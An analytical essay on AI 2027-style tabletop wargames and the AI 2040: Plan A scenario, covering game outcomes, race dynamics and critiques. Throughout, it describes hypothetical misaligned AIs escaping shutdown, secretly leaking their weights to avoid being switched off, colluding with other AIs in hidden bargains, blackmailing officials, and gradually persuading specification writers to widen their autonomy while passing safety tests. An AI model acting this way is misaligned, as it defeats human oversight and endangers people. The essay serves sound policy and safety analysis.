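| Undated | Optimal China | Power-seeking within ethical limits | AIs won | A player |

The table covers at most 17 games, and may cover fewer because the Washington game could be one of the three or four that Kokotajlo mentioned. It leaves out the Warsaw game that Sentient Futures ran to test strategies for animal advocates, and the "rather hopeful" game among national security people that Mowshowitz had only heard about.

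In about four of these games, misaligned AI won or the players judged that it would. About four others seem to have gone well for humans. This even split is very weak evidence about the other 80 or so games, because the people who described these games picked them for being interesting.

### A shutdown that came too late

The Washington game is the best-documented case of humans agreeing to stop and losing anyway. *Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes the exercise only as "based on AI 2027" and doesn't name the organiser, which may have been the AI Futures Project or somebody else using the scenario. The account appeared in David Scott Krueger's newsletter, *The Real AI*, about a year after the game. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, so the players probably met that year.

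Krueger is a safety researcher at Mila, the University of Montreal's AI lab, and heads Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with AI risks. In the full title of his essay *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), he calls all other efforts at resilience meaningless if humanity goes extinct.

The players in Washington had a clear warning and got the servers unplugged worldwide, but the AI escaped during the few months this took. Krueger thought they had made their position worse by switching off every AI that might have been able to compete with the escaped one, and then behaving as though they had unlimited time to build AIs they understood.

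Three or four of the games that Kokotajlo remembered ended in a very similar situation. Nearly all the big data centres were off, and an international consortium was working out how to rebuild AI slowly and openly. The United States, China or both had a secret project running on a small number of smuggled chips. A rogue AI was moving from one collection of laptops to another while the police hunted it. Time ran out before a winner was clear.

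Kokotajlo considered that position undecided, whereas the players in Washington had called theirs lost. The disagreement is about what an AI can do with very little computing power. The AI Futures Project estimates that about 99% of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centres. If progress depended only on computing power, a fugitive AI that somehow controlled the entire remaining 1% would need more than eight years to do research that took the data centres a month. It would also need human allies and some way of protecting them from the authorities. However, it could blackmail an official or persuade a billionaire to help without doing any research. Kokotajlo said he would never bet too heavily against the smartest mind on the planet.

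The consortium could switch on some AIs to hunt the escaped AI. Krueger discussed alignment researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that if developers know how to align AI, aligned AIs can copy any strategy a rogue AI might use, and the side with more resources should generally win. After a shutdown, humans have almost all the resources but no AI they trust to use them. Krueger worried that fighting back would mean racing to hand power to other AIs, perhaps indefinitely, since another rogue AI could always be hiding.

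The shutdowns come late partly because leaders, according to Kokotajlo, let the situation get out of hand before they reverse course, often after a specific incident such as an AI escaping from a data centre. Once an AI has escaped, shutting down data centres can no longer solve the whole problem. The length of a turn may add to the delay. If an AI escapes in one turn, and leaders negotiate in the next and send inspectors in the turn after that, the AI may have had several months before the inspectors arrive.

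Kokotajlo also draws some hope from these games. Players didn't agree to unplug data centres in most of them, but they did so often enough to convince him that policies nobody will discuss today could become possible very quickly. He compares this to the alliance between the United States and the Soviet Union, which was out of the question until Hitler invaded the Soviet Union. This seems a fair reading of the players' behaviour, though real leaders might need a disaster on the scale of that invasion to change their minds.

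There has been one real escape, though a much smaller one. In July 2026, AI that OpenAI was testing broke out of its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, but no government shut down data centres in response.

### One person in charge

The strongest public claim about concentration of power is that "so many" of the games end with one person taking over the world. The claim has no number attached and comes from the programme's own description of the Win-Win Podcast's *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025). It dates from April 2025, when the group had run perhaps a third of its games.

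Kokotajlo described one game of this kind to 80,000 Hours. The developers had aligned the AIs, and an intense struggle broke out over who would control them. The American president won, became dictator, and made a deal with Xi Jinping to split the world between them. Europe, other powers, and many people in the United States tried to stop this, but Kokotajlo didn't think they had much success. He mentioned the game while listing Plan A games that had gone wrong, so the United States and China had probably begun with an informal agreement to slow down.

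A game like that can happen because "aligned" on the AI player's card can mean either that the AI does what its controller says or that it wants what is good for humanity. The first kind will help a would-be dictator as readily as anyone else. The second may refuse, as one American AI did when it stopped improving its capabilities for leaders it distrusted. Humans stay in control of the first kind, so it matters a great deal which humans they are. During a power struggle inside an American company in "Optimal China", for example, it mattered who physically controlled the computers and who wrote the AI's standing instructions.

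Solving alignment can therefore lead to a dictatorship instead of an AI takeover. Kokotajlo described a similar pattern in typical games, where players run into problems of concentrated power when the AIs turn out to be aligned.

The head of the leading company can end up with more power than any government official without a coup. If the government isn't paying attention, as sometimes happens in these games, continuing to run the company is enough.

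The format probably makes all this look easier than it would be. One person plays the president and another plays the chief executive, so a single decision at the table stands for the cooperation of thousands of people. A real president who ordered troops into a company's data centres would need generals to pass on the order and judges to let it stand, and most games have nobody playing either role. At The Curve, one die roll decided control of the merged American project.

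Kokotajlo would reply that superintelligence removes this protection. He told 80,000 Hours that a president can't do much with nuclear weapons against domestic opponents, whereas superintelligence is useful in every kind of struggle, including internal politics. If AIs can do the work of the soldiers and officials, it matters much less whether those people refuse. Generals and judges can still stop a president who relies on them, but only before AIs can replace them. A game with three-month turns can easily skip over that period.

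### Why players hand decisions to AI

Mowshowitz left The Curve thinking that players are drawn, even more strongly than he had realised, to the decision to trust the AIs at some point and accept that everyone is doomed if the AIs are misaligned. The AIs only have to look helpful to win that trust, because each player fears that a rival will delegate first.

The argument first claims that delegating gives an advantage, because late in a game the AIs think far faster than people and a general who approves every order slows down their own side. This is plausible for cyberattacks but less so for anything that requires moving physical objects, since a fleet takes just as long to cross an ocean whoever gives the order. A general could also approve the overall plan and let the AI carry it out, but approval means little once nobody can understand the plan. The player who described "Optimal China"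 thought that everyone important would soon need an AI adviser, and that the AIs would use any conflict between humans for their own ends. In a game, the facilitator also decides how much a player gains by delegating.

The argument also holds only if coming second would be unbearable. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in 2025 that the race would be existential if only one side were racing. He said there is a strong norm against using nuclear weapons on a neighbour but none against using superintelligence. If leaders hadn't understood this, he said, their own superintelligences would work it out and tell them.

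That last step should worry a careful leader, because a misaligned AI would also advise its government to race in order to gain more power. The advice is therefore almost no help to a president deciding whether to race. A president who expects the AI to be misaligned also gains nothing by winning with it, however bad it would be to lose to China.

The argument depends most on the premise that rivals will delegate regardless of what one does. An invented example shows why. Suppose a leader values winning outright at 100, sharing the outcome with the rival at 60, losing to the rival at 20 and an AI takeover at zero. China has stolen the American AI, so both countries run the same one, and it is misaligned for both or for neither. The leader puts the chance of misalignment at 30%.

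If the rival delegates, holding back is worth 14 to the leader (a 70% chance of 20), and delegating is worth 42 (a 70% chance of 60). If the rival holds back, holding back is worth 60 to the leader, and delegating is worth 70. The leader does better by delegating in both cases, and so does the rival. They therefore both delegate and get 42 each, though they would have got 60 each if both had held back.

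If the leader instead thinks the chance of misalignment is 50%, delegating is still the better response to a rival who delegates. It is worth 30, against 10 for holding back, because holding back gives no protection from the rival's AI. But if the rival holds back, delegating is worth only 50 and holding back is worth 60. Each leader would now prefer to hold back if they were sure the other would too.

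The fear of losing to a rival who delegates doesn't make delegation inevitable. With these values, a leader will want to cheat on any agreement if they put the risk below 40%, but will want to keep one that both sides can check if they put it above 40%. Evidence that AI is dangerous is much more useful when data centres can be inspected, and vice versa. The late shutdowns in the games fit this fairly well, since leaders who had been racing agreed to stop together once a rogue AI had made the danger obvious.

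Better evidence might not be enough, though. In one game that Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours, AIs at several companies openly warned that they probably couldn't align the next generation, and they recommended a pause. The chief executives told them to go faster, because they didn't believe their competitors would stop and thought one of them would win otherwise. The decision is hard to blame on deception, since the AIs had advised against trusting their successors.

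The weakest part of the argument is probably the inference from how players behaved to how real leaders would behave. A president, who has something real to lose, might be more cautious about the AI than a player, or more frightened of China.

### Why a raw share would mislead

If the AI Futures Project counted how many of its games ended with humans losing to misaligned AI or to a dictator, the result would depend heavily on how often the AI was misaligned to begin with.

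How often humans lose depends partly on the odds the organisers set for the roll that decides whether the AI is misaligned. For example, if the AI is misaligned in 60% of games, and humans lose 80% of those games and 10% of the others, they lose 52% of all games (48% with a misaligned AI and 4% without). If the organisers lower the odds of misalignment to 30% and the players do exactly as well as before in each kind of game, humans lose 31% (24% plus 7%).

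It isn't certain that every game uses a dice roll to determine whether the AIs are aligned. Adler and the players at The Curve described dice, but in both of his interviews with 80,000 Hours, Kokotajlo described the person playing the AIs as making that decision. He may have been speaking loosely. If players do choose, the share of misaligned AIs partly reflects how many players wanted to play a villain.

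Publishing the two rates separately would be more useful. A reader who thought real AI had a 10% chance of being misaligned could then weight the 80% and 10% rates accordingly and get 17%, and a more pessimistic reader could use a higher chance. Mixed goals, such as good intentions with a habit of cheating, would need their own rate.

Chance matters too when there are so few games. If humans had lost 15 of 30 games, the 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 33% to 67%. With 50 losses in 100 games, it would run from about 40% to 60%. Even these intervals are too narrow, because the games aren't independent. The same few people facilitate many of them, and some players come back. If a facilitator tends to rule that escaped AIs survive, that ruling will recur across games, and adding more games won't average it out.

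Some games also stop before the outcome is settled. A tally would have to count the three or four with a fugitive AI as losses, as draws or not at all. The time limit probably affects the results more generally, since an AI that needs three years to rebuild its power can't win a game that covers only one year.

The players are also not a random sample, which could skew the outcomes either way. People who already worry about AI may start a race because they expect one, or they may be more willing than ordinary politicians to believe a warning and pause.

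People describe only some games in public, which adds another selection effect. For example, misaligned AI might win 60 games out of 100, mostly by the expected route, while people write about only five of those games and about ten of the other 40. AI would then win in only a third of the 15 public accounts, and a reader would badly underestimate its real win rate. If players preferred to write about disasters, a reader would overestimate it.

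A structured study of *Intelligence Rising* identified recurring patterns in how people played, based on the experience of facilitators who had overseen 43 games in four years.

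## Games with changed premises, and AI 2040: Plan A

About ten of the AI Futures Project's roughly 100 games used the Plan A premise, an informal agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. The players still had to decide whether to go through with it and on what terms. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that these games had gone "much better on average" than the others. In July 2026 the group published the policy behind these games as a scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

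### Which government wants the pause

One player has compared a game of this kind, in which the US government wanted to slow down, with one in which the Chinese government did. In the first, the US executive branch was much more worried about AI, and much more competent, than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and humans won easily. In the second, "Optimal China", the Chinese government was the worried and competent one, and it would accept neither human extinction nor American dominance through AI. Everyone else played the leading companies, the safety community and Europe as they expected the real ones to behave, and the AIs won easily.

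Both games probably took place after mid-2025. The earlier one already had a premise close to Plan A, and the AI Futures Project said at the launch of *AI 2040* that it had spent most of the past year on the scenario.

The player attributed the difference to each side's best alternative to a deal. If talks fail, the United States probably wins the race and runs some risk of an AI takeover, while China probably loses. When the Americans propose a pause, China gladly accepts almost any terms that give it a share of the future. But China has nothing to offer Americans who don't care about takeover when it proposes the pause itself. In the game, China couldn't even get economic partners such as Brazil to support its proposal, because they were afraid to oppose the United States.

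An invented example shows how a deal can depend on the American government's estimate of the risk of AI takeover. Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 points of future influence. If the race continues, either an AI takes over or the United States gets all 100. A deal removes the risk of takeover and splits the points. If the American government puts the risk at 50%, it expects 50 points from racing, so it gains from any deal that gives China less than 50. If it puts the risk at 5%, it gains only if China gets less than 5. If China insists on 30, the two sides can agree only if the American government puts the risk above 30%. China's own estimate makes no difference, because China gets nothing from the race either way.

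Kokotajlo thought China could have played more boldly and pushed for a deal earlier, and he wanted to try the game again. In the example, playing boldly would mean reducing what the Americans expect from racing. If China could credibly threaten to cut the Americans' chance of winning to 60%, they would expect only 57 points even with a 5% risk of takeover, and giving China 30 would again be worthwhile. Such a threat might involve Taiwan or sabotage, so it could also start the war the deal is supposed to prevent.

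China also had little time, because the game opened about nine months before superintelligence, or about five turns at the usual pace. A late start hurts a government that must build a coalition before anyone will listen to it more than one that can simply make an offer.

The two games don't isolate the effect of changing the government, because the players and the AI's goals may also have differed. The bargaining argument supports the player's conclusion better than the results do. The organisers could test that conclusion by giving the same group the same AI card twice and changing only which government is worried.

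### An AI that passed its safety tests honestly

The AI in "Optimal China" wanted power but kept to certain ethical limits. The American companies' safety tests didn't detect its desire for power, because they mainly checked for flagrant misbehaviour that the AI would have avoided anyway. At The Curve, Labenz had worried about an AI that recognises a test and hides its intentions. This AI didn't need to hide anything, because it would have sincerely refused if testers had asked it to falsify a result or help with a weapon.

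The player knew of no good tests for power-seeking or persuasion, and said this was because a suitable test environment is hard to build. A tester can find out in a minute whether a model will write malicious code, but testing whether it will slowly make itself indispensable to a cabinet would take several months and a setting that resembles a cabinet.

The AI's goals also included following its specification, for which the players used OpenAI's published one. The AI prioritized principles such as human rights first, then its system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before it starts work. Copies with different system prompts often came into conflict.

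The player saw a way for an AI that follows its specification and accepts correction to become dangerous through persuasion. People write the specification, and by this stage they ask the AI for advice. Suppose the AI sincerely recommends that the next version of the specification let it act without approval in emergencies. The writers agree, and the company trains the next model on the new text. That model recommends a broader definition of an emergency. Every model in the series obeys its specification and passes every compliance test, because the testers compare each model with a text that has moved towards the AI's own values.

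### Takeover by persuasion

The player concluded that an AI could in effect take over the world by persuasion early in a game, when it was very good at persuading people but not yet superhuman. He or she doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive as the ones in the games. The facilitator's rulings largely determine how persuasive an AI is in a game.

In an interview with Kokotajlo on Lawfare, a site about law and national security, the host Kevin Frazier cited research by Jillian Fisher at the University of Washington suggesting that even a subtly biased chatbot can start to change its users' views. Kokotajlo was concerned about the scale, because if 100 million Americans use a chatbot that secretly favours one candidate, a slight effect on each of them could matter in an election.

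The adviser in the games has a harder job, because it has to persuade a few powerful people of a great deal. A president who asks an AI what to do knows it is making a case but doesn't know its goals. The AI might do better to argue frankly for a policy than to drop hints for months. Other people could then read its argument and answer it.

Evidence about ordinary users doesn't show that an AI could talk a head of government into giving up power. A voter loses nothing by changing their mind about a policy, while a leader who gave up power would lose a great deal and has rivals and aides who would object.

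### Missiles, Taiwan and the number of AIs

During "Optimal China", conventional missile strikes destroyed data centres that held much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan, which makes most new chips, far more important. For example, if the world's stock of chips equals 30 months of Taiwan's production, one more month adds about 3%. Destroying four fifths of that stock would leave six months' worth, and one more month would then add about 17%. The player pointed out that a technical change could have the same effect. If someone found a far more efficient kind of AI that needed a new type of chip, the existing stock would lose much of its value, and whoever made the new chips would gain.

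The player's account also started an argument about how many AIs a game should contain. One reader expected future AIs to get most of their goals from their instructions rather than from training. In that case, a million copies with the same weights but different instructions would in effect be a million equally intelligent AIs. The reader thought that giving the AI player one to four sets of instructions was a large simplification.

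An organiser replied that computing power is spread very unevenly. In the game, the copies running in OpenAI's data centres had nearly the same instructions and worked together. They made up about 20% of all AIs at the start and slightly over half at one point. The five largest factions controlled roughly 90% of the world's computing power, money and access to powerful people. The many small AIs could cause trouble and give warnings but couldn't decide much.

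This is a reasonable way to run a game with 12 people, but less so for play after a pause, when the large data centres are off and mostly the small AIs remain. The player noted that the public's AIs hadn't changed the result in this game but could have if there had been a pause.

### Changes made by other groups

Sentient Futures kept the mechanics of the AI 2027 exercise but changed its subject. It ran the game in Warsaw in September 2025. The scenario began in January 2029, with China introducing an AI system for raising caged chickens in China and parts of Africa. In the first round, the United States banned cultivated meat by executive order, and the American industry never recovered. Advocates campaigned heavily against the Chinese system in Africa, with little effect on shoppers because the chicken was cheap and plentiful. An agreement between the superpowers to pause AI soon collapsed,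 and by the last turn China was stockpiling food for a war.

Every run of the animal welfare game ended with the United States and China moving towards war. The organisers had changed the subject but kept the AI race, and midway through the game they announced that American companies had built AGI. The similar endings therefore mainly show how strongly the race influences the outcome when it is part of the starting state. The players were also leaders of the animal movement, with expertise in farming and advocacy but not in how Beijing would act in a crisis.

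The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, varied the premises more systematically, though in written studies rather than games. Its team used Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast as one of its models and exchanged informal feedback with the *AI 2027* team. It listed 25 factors that might shape the future of AI and narrowed them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether at least 20 countries or regions sign a binding safety agreement. The team discarded any of the 512 possible combinations of answers that it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest. The resulting five scenarios (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) include a plateau in AI abilities as well as a rapid takeoff.

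Ten games could cover only about 2% of those combinations, even if each used a different set of answers. The AI Futures Project's games also nearly always assume that AI is about to automate AI research. The Centre's team thought the superpowers were unlikely to start an all-out AI race without that ability, and games that include it can't test this view.

### What AI 2040 proposes

Six people, led by Thomas Larsen, wrote *AI 2040*. In the scenario, AI becomes the main issue of the 2028 presidential election, and the new president has to choose between five plans. Under Plan D, the companies race as fast as they can. Plan C uses a few months of the American lead for safety work, and Plan B does the same while sabotaging China's projects. Plan S shuts down AI development. Plan A is a deal with China. The two governments reach it in 2029, about a year before superintelligence would otherwise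 arrive, and delay superintelligence until 2040.

AI continues to improve under the deal, and by the mid-2030s it is as good as top experts in nearly every field, as well as faster and cheaper. Development then pauses at that level while huge numbers of these AIs help work out how to align smarter ones. The pause can last indefinitely if they don't succeed. Meanwhile, the economy roughly doubles every year. By 2036 or 2037 only 8% of Americans have jobs, and everyone receives a dividend from the AI economy.

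The plan relies on what its authors call total research transparency. New chips go to data centres where inspectors from several countries make sure all research and training is logged and published. Data centres that only serve customers keep their users' conversations private, and restrictions on the connections between their chips make training a new model there very inefficient. Publication lets outside scientists check a company's safety work and makes it harder to build an AI with secret loyalties. It also helps trailing companies catch up, so that no single company or country has a monopoly.

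The world continues to build data centres during a slowdown deal, so if the deal collapses, the race restarts with far more computing power. The researcher Tom Davidson compared this danger to dry tinder. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that, as a rough guess, ten times the computing power makes AI research three times as fast, and a hundred times makes it ten times as fast. If the final stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year before the deal, a hundredfold increase would cut it to about five weeks.

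*AI 2040: Plan A* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction". Each superpower can switch off and destroy the new data centres if the deal fails, leaving roughly the computing power that existed when they signed it. In a cruder version, for governments that don't trust a switch, the United States builds its data centres in Mongolia and China builds its own in Canada. In a crisis each country could easily seize the other's machines, so the owners would destroy them first. Kokotajlo described this as a less escalatory substitute for the missiles that frightened governments might otherwise fire at each other's data centres.

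### Scenario scrutiny

*AI 2040: Plan A* is written as a story because the AI Futures Project thinks most AI policies fail a test it calls scenario scrutiny. The test is to write down a detailed, plausible future in which the policy makes things better, and to notice where the story gets difficult. The project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* applies the test to laws that make AI companies liable for harm. A liability law passed the year before is unlikely to settle whether OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4. The law might still prevent smaller harms, but anyone who proposed it as the main solution would have to reconsider.

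A scenario writer has to ask whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. Stories about treaties often fail this test because the writer forgets that each country is looking for a way out of the treaty. The AI Futures Project says in a footnote that its tabletop exercise is useful because each participant pursues the goals of an assigned role, which produces scenarios "roughly in equilibrium".

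The claim is plausible for obvious moves. When a person is playing China, it's hard to forget that China might cheat. But Kokotajlo thought the player in "Optimal China" had missed better options, so that game wasn't in equilibrium. Players with half an hour per turn will miss many opportunities. A reader of the essay objected that real leaders don't reliably follow their interests either. In the reader's example, Xi Jinping insults Donald Trump on television, which would change American policy a great deal without changing either country's incentives. Games may handle this better than written scenarios, because a person playing the president can get angry.

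The essay also admits that writing a detailed story can make its author too confident in it, because people tend to think events are more likely when they are easy to imagine. Kokotajlo considers wargames a stricter test because they include someone whose job is to break the plan. On Lawfare, he gave the example of the Battle of Midway in 1942. In one Japanese rehearsal of the attack, the person playing the Americans had a fleet waiting to the north and destroyed the Japanese force. The Japanese officers dismissed the result because they believed the Americans didn't know they were coming, but the Americans did know and did what the player had done.

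### Which parts of the plan came from games

*AI 2040* lists tabletop exercises in its introduction as one of several sources, along with experience at OpenAI and conversations with company experts and policymakers. It doesn't match the sources to parts of the plan, so readers have to infer which features came from the games.

Verification seems the most likely idea to have come from the games, since Kokotajlo had already linked his interest in it to them in 2025. But its place in the timeline came from writing the scenario. The team's draft had the two countries agree to a pause before either built a superhuman coder. The team then noticed that much of the technology for checking such a pause didn't exist, so they added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story. This changed the team's actual policy priorities.

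One game supports total research transparency. Its players tried a cruder form of Plan A, in which governments limited how much computing power went into AI development but couldn't see what anyone used it for. Because they couldn't tell safe work from dangerous work, they kept tightening the limits. Few people could work with advanced AIs, and the AIs couldn't do alignment research themselves, so humanity was hardly any safer after a couple of years. Then a new administration took office and lifted the limits. AI development quickly reached superintelligence, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thought roughly two games had gone this way.

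The game is a good example of a pause that uses up time without achieving anything, but it probably isn't where the idea came from. Kokotajlo described the game as recent in the month *AI 2040* came out. He had argued for total transparency against co-authors who thought ordinary auditing would be enough, and he told 80,000 Hours this was because he didn't trust ordinary auditors.

The destruction of data centres resembles the missile strikes in "Optimal China", but the idea also has a published source. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), an earlier proposal that states deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The game is more useful for finding a weakness in the plan. Kokotajlo gave a conflict over Taiwan as an example of how the deal might collapse. If both sides then destroyed their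 new data centres, each month of Taiwanese chip production would become much more valuable, so the safety mechanism would raise the stakes of the conflict.

Secret projects running on smuggled chips appear in both the games and the plan. AI 2040: Plan A relies on a quantitative model to estimate how fast such a project could progress, and a model suits that question better than a facilitator's guess.

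At least one game counts against the plan. When 80,000 Hours asked whether Plan A might help a president who wanted to become a dictator, Kokotajlo said this was "totally false", because slower progress and open research make it harder for anyone to get far ahead. But he also reported a game, probably with Plan A premises, in which the president did become dictator and divided the world with Xi. Perhaps those players had also left out the transparency. Kokotajlo didn't remember the details, which is unfortunate because the officers at Midway explained away this kind of result.

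The success of the Plan A games also needs some discounting, because the organisers assumed the hardest step, which is getting the two superpowers to agree in principle. Better endings are to be expected after such an agreement. Even so, about two games in ten ended in an AI takeover. Kokotajlo puts the real chance of total catastrophe under Plan A at roughly 15%. The games can't confirm that estimate, because two failures in ten are compatible with any underlying rate from about 3% to 56%.

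### The scenario about competing AIs

The group's 2026 scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* shows more clearly what the games contributed. Its main author wrote it in a research training programme with the team's help. In the scenario, OpenBrain's Agent-4 expects its developers to shut it down, so it secretly helps Chinese hackers steal its weights. It allies with DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned. It then leaks its weights onto the internet and offers its services to dozens of governments that fear the United States, and more than a dozen accept.

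After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre in the United Arab Emirates, the two misaligned AIs approach the AI the Americans trust. The two agree to leave Earth alone in return for three quarters of the rest of the universe. Governments sign a public treaty that shuts down about 90% of AI computing power for a few months, and most never learn of the private bargain behind it.

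In a comment published with the scenario, Kokotajlo said he found so much upheaval followed by a grand treaty a bit too fast and too optimistic. But he took the possibility seriously because similar things happened "quite often" in the exercises. The AI Futures Project openly says here that the games made the plot seem more likely to one of its forecasters, though they didn't change the plot itself.

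The most original part of the plot came from one person writing for months and owes little to the games. Kokotajlo had watched people play rogue AIs for over a year, but he wrote that he hadn't carefully considered what two misaligned AIs might do together after such a theft until he read the scenario. The deniable theft had never come up at any of the dozens of wargame tables either. Kokotajlo also conceded that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, when a real AI would probably have resisted.

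### Assuming a willing government

In *Introducing Plan A*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander explained that America makes only good choices in *AI 2040*, while everyone else behaves naturally and tries to thwart America when doing so benefits them. He called the story "a crazy thing to try releasing". Kokotajlo said on Lawfare that the scenario assumes the government does what the authors recommend. They present what happens after that as a prediction.

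Critics doubt that the first part can be separated from the rest. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that Plan A wins China over with access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would find hardest to accept. Beijing would see a deal that kept a decisive American lead as containment. Being able to inspect compliance with a deal doesn't produce one that both sides want. Friedman also objects to the idea that Chinese leaders will agree once they understand the stakes, since they may understand them and still disagree.

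"Optimal China" supports his central point. Its Chinese government fully understood the danger, but there was still no deal because the Americans preferred their chances in the race. The Plan A games don't test his objection, since they begin after both governments have agreed to a deal. The ordinary games come closer to testing it. In those, leaders sometimes agreed to shut AI down, but usually after something had gone badly wrong and too late to help.

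A reader of the launch post thought Plan A had overlooked the most tempting option for an American government, taking over the AI companies. The companies are unpopular, the legal powers exist, and a candidate who promised a takeover would have the simplest message in the election. The objection is strong, partly because players in the group's own games keep choosing this option. The government merged the American projects in one game at The Curve and took control of the leading company in a later one. Plan A keeps the companies private and aims for dozens of them around the world to reach the frontier.

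*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* welcomes the proposal for open research but considers the plan only half a deal. The plan explains at length how governments would watch each other's computing power and threaten to destroy it, but says almost nothing about how they would make decisions together. Another reader tested this with a short scenario. An Indian company publishes a dataset that is supposed to make its AI more pleasant to use. Academics suspect that it has also made the AI smarter, although the standard tests don't show it. They write to the American regulator, which is already busy with complaints about a biased European model, a Brazilian one that is too persuasive and a data centre that is harming fish. Critics had been asked to apply scenario scrutiny to the plan, and this reader did so in a paragraph. A tabletop exercise set in 2033 could take it further, with one person playing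 the overworked regulator and another the Indian company.

Plan A's authors mainly answer that they don't expect it to happen, and they put the chance of it or something like it at 5 to 20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Alexander remembered Kokotajlo defending the scenario as a minimum standard. When a politician proposes banning data centres or retraining workers, voters can ask where that leads and whether it ends at least as well as Plan A. This is a fair way to compare plans, but a plan with good results and a small chance of adoption may still be worth less than a modest one that a legislature would pass.

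Kokotajlo also thinks that political will can change quickly. After OpenAI's test agents escaped in July 2026, he raised his estimate for Plan A from 15% to 18% and lowered his estimate for an unrestrained race from 30% to 20%. He was encouraged when about 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition for governments to be able to slow AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic called the petition reasonable.

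The researcher Richard Ngo argued that the group reinforces the idea of a race with China by building its plans around it, when it could say that nobody wins a race to build something they can't control. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that Ngo might be right, though he had wanted to start from what policymakers in Washington already believe. Kokotajlo also regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario before the deal with China. He would now have the United States regulate its own companies first and then ask China to do the same, a change he credited mostly to feedback from other people. A government that has already restricted its own companies is more credible in negotiations, and its rules take effect even if the talks fail. The games could test this approach by starting with American companies already under strict rules and no agreement yet from China.
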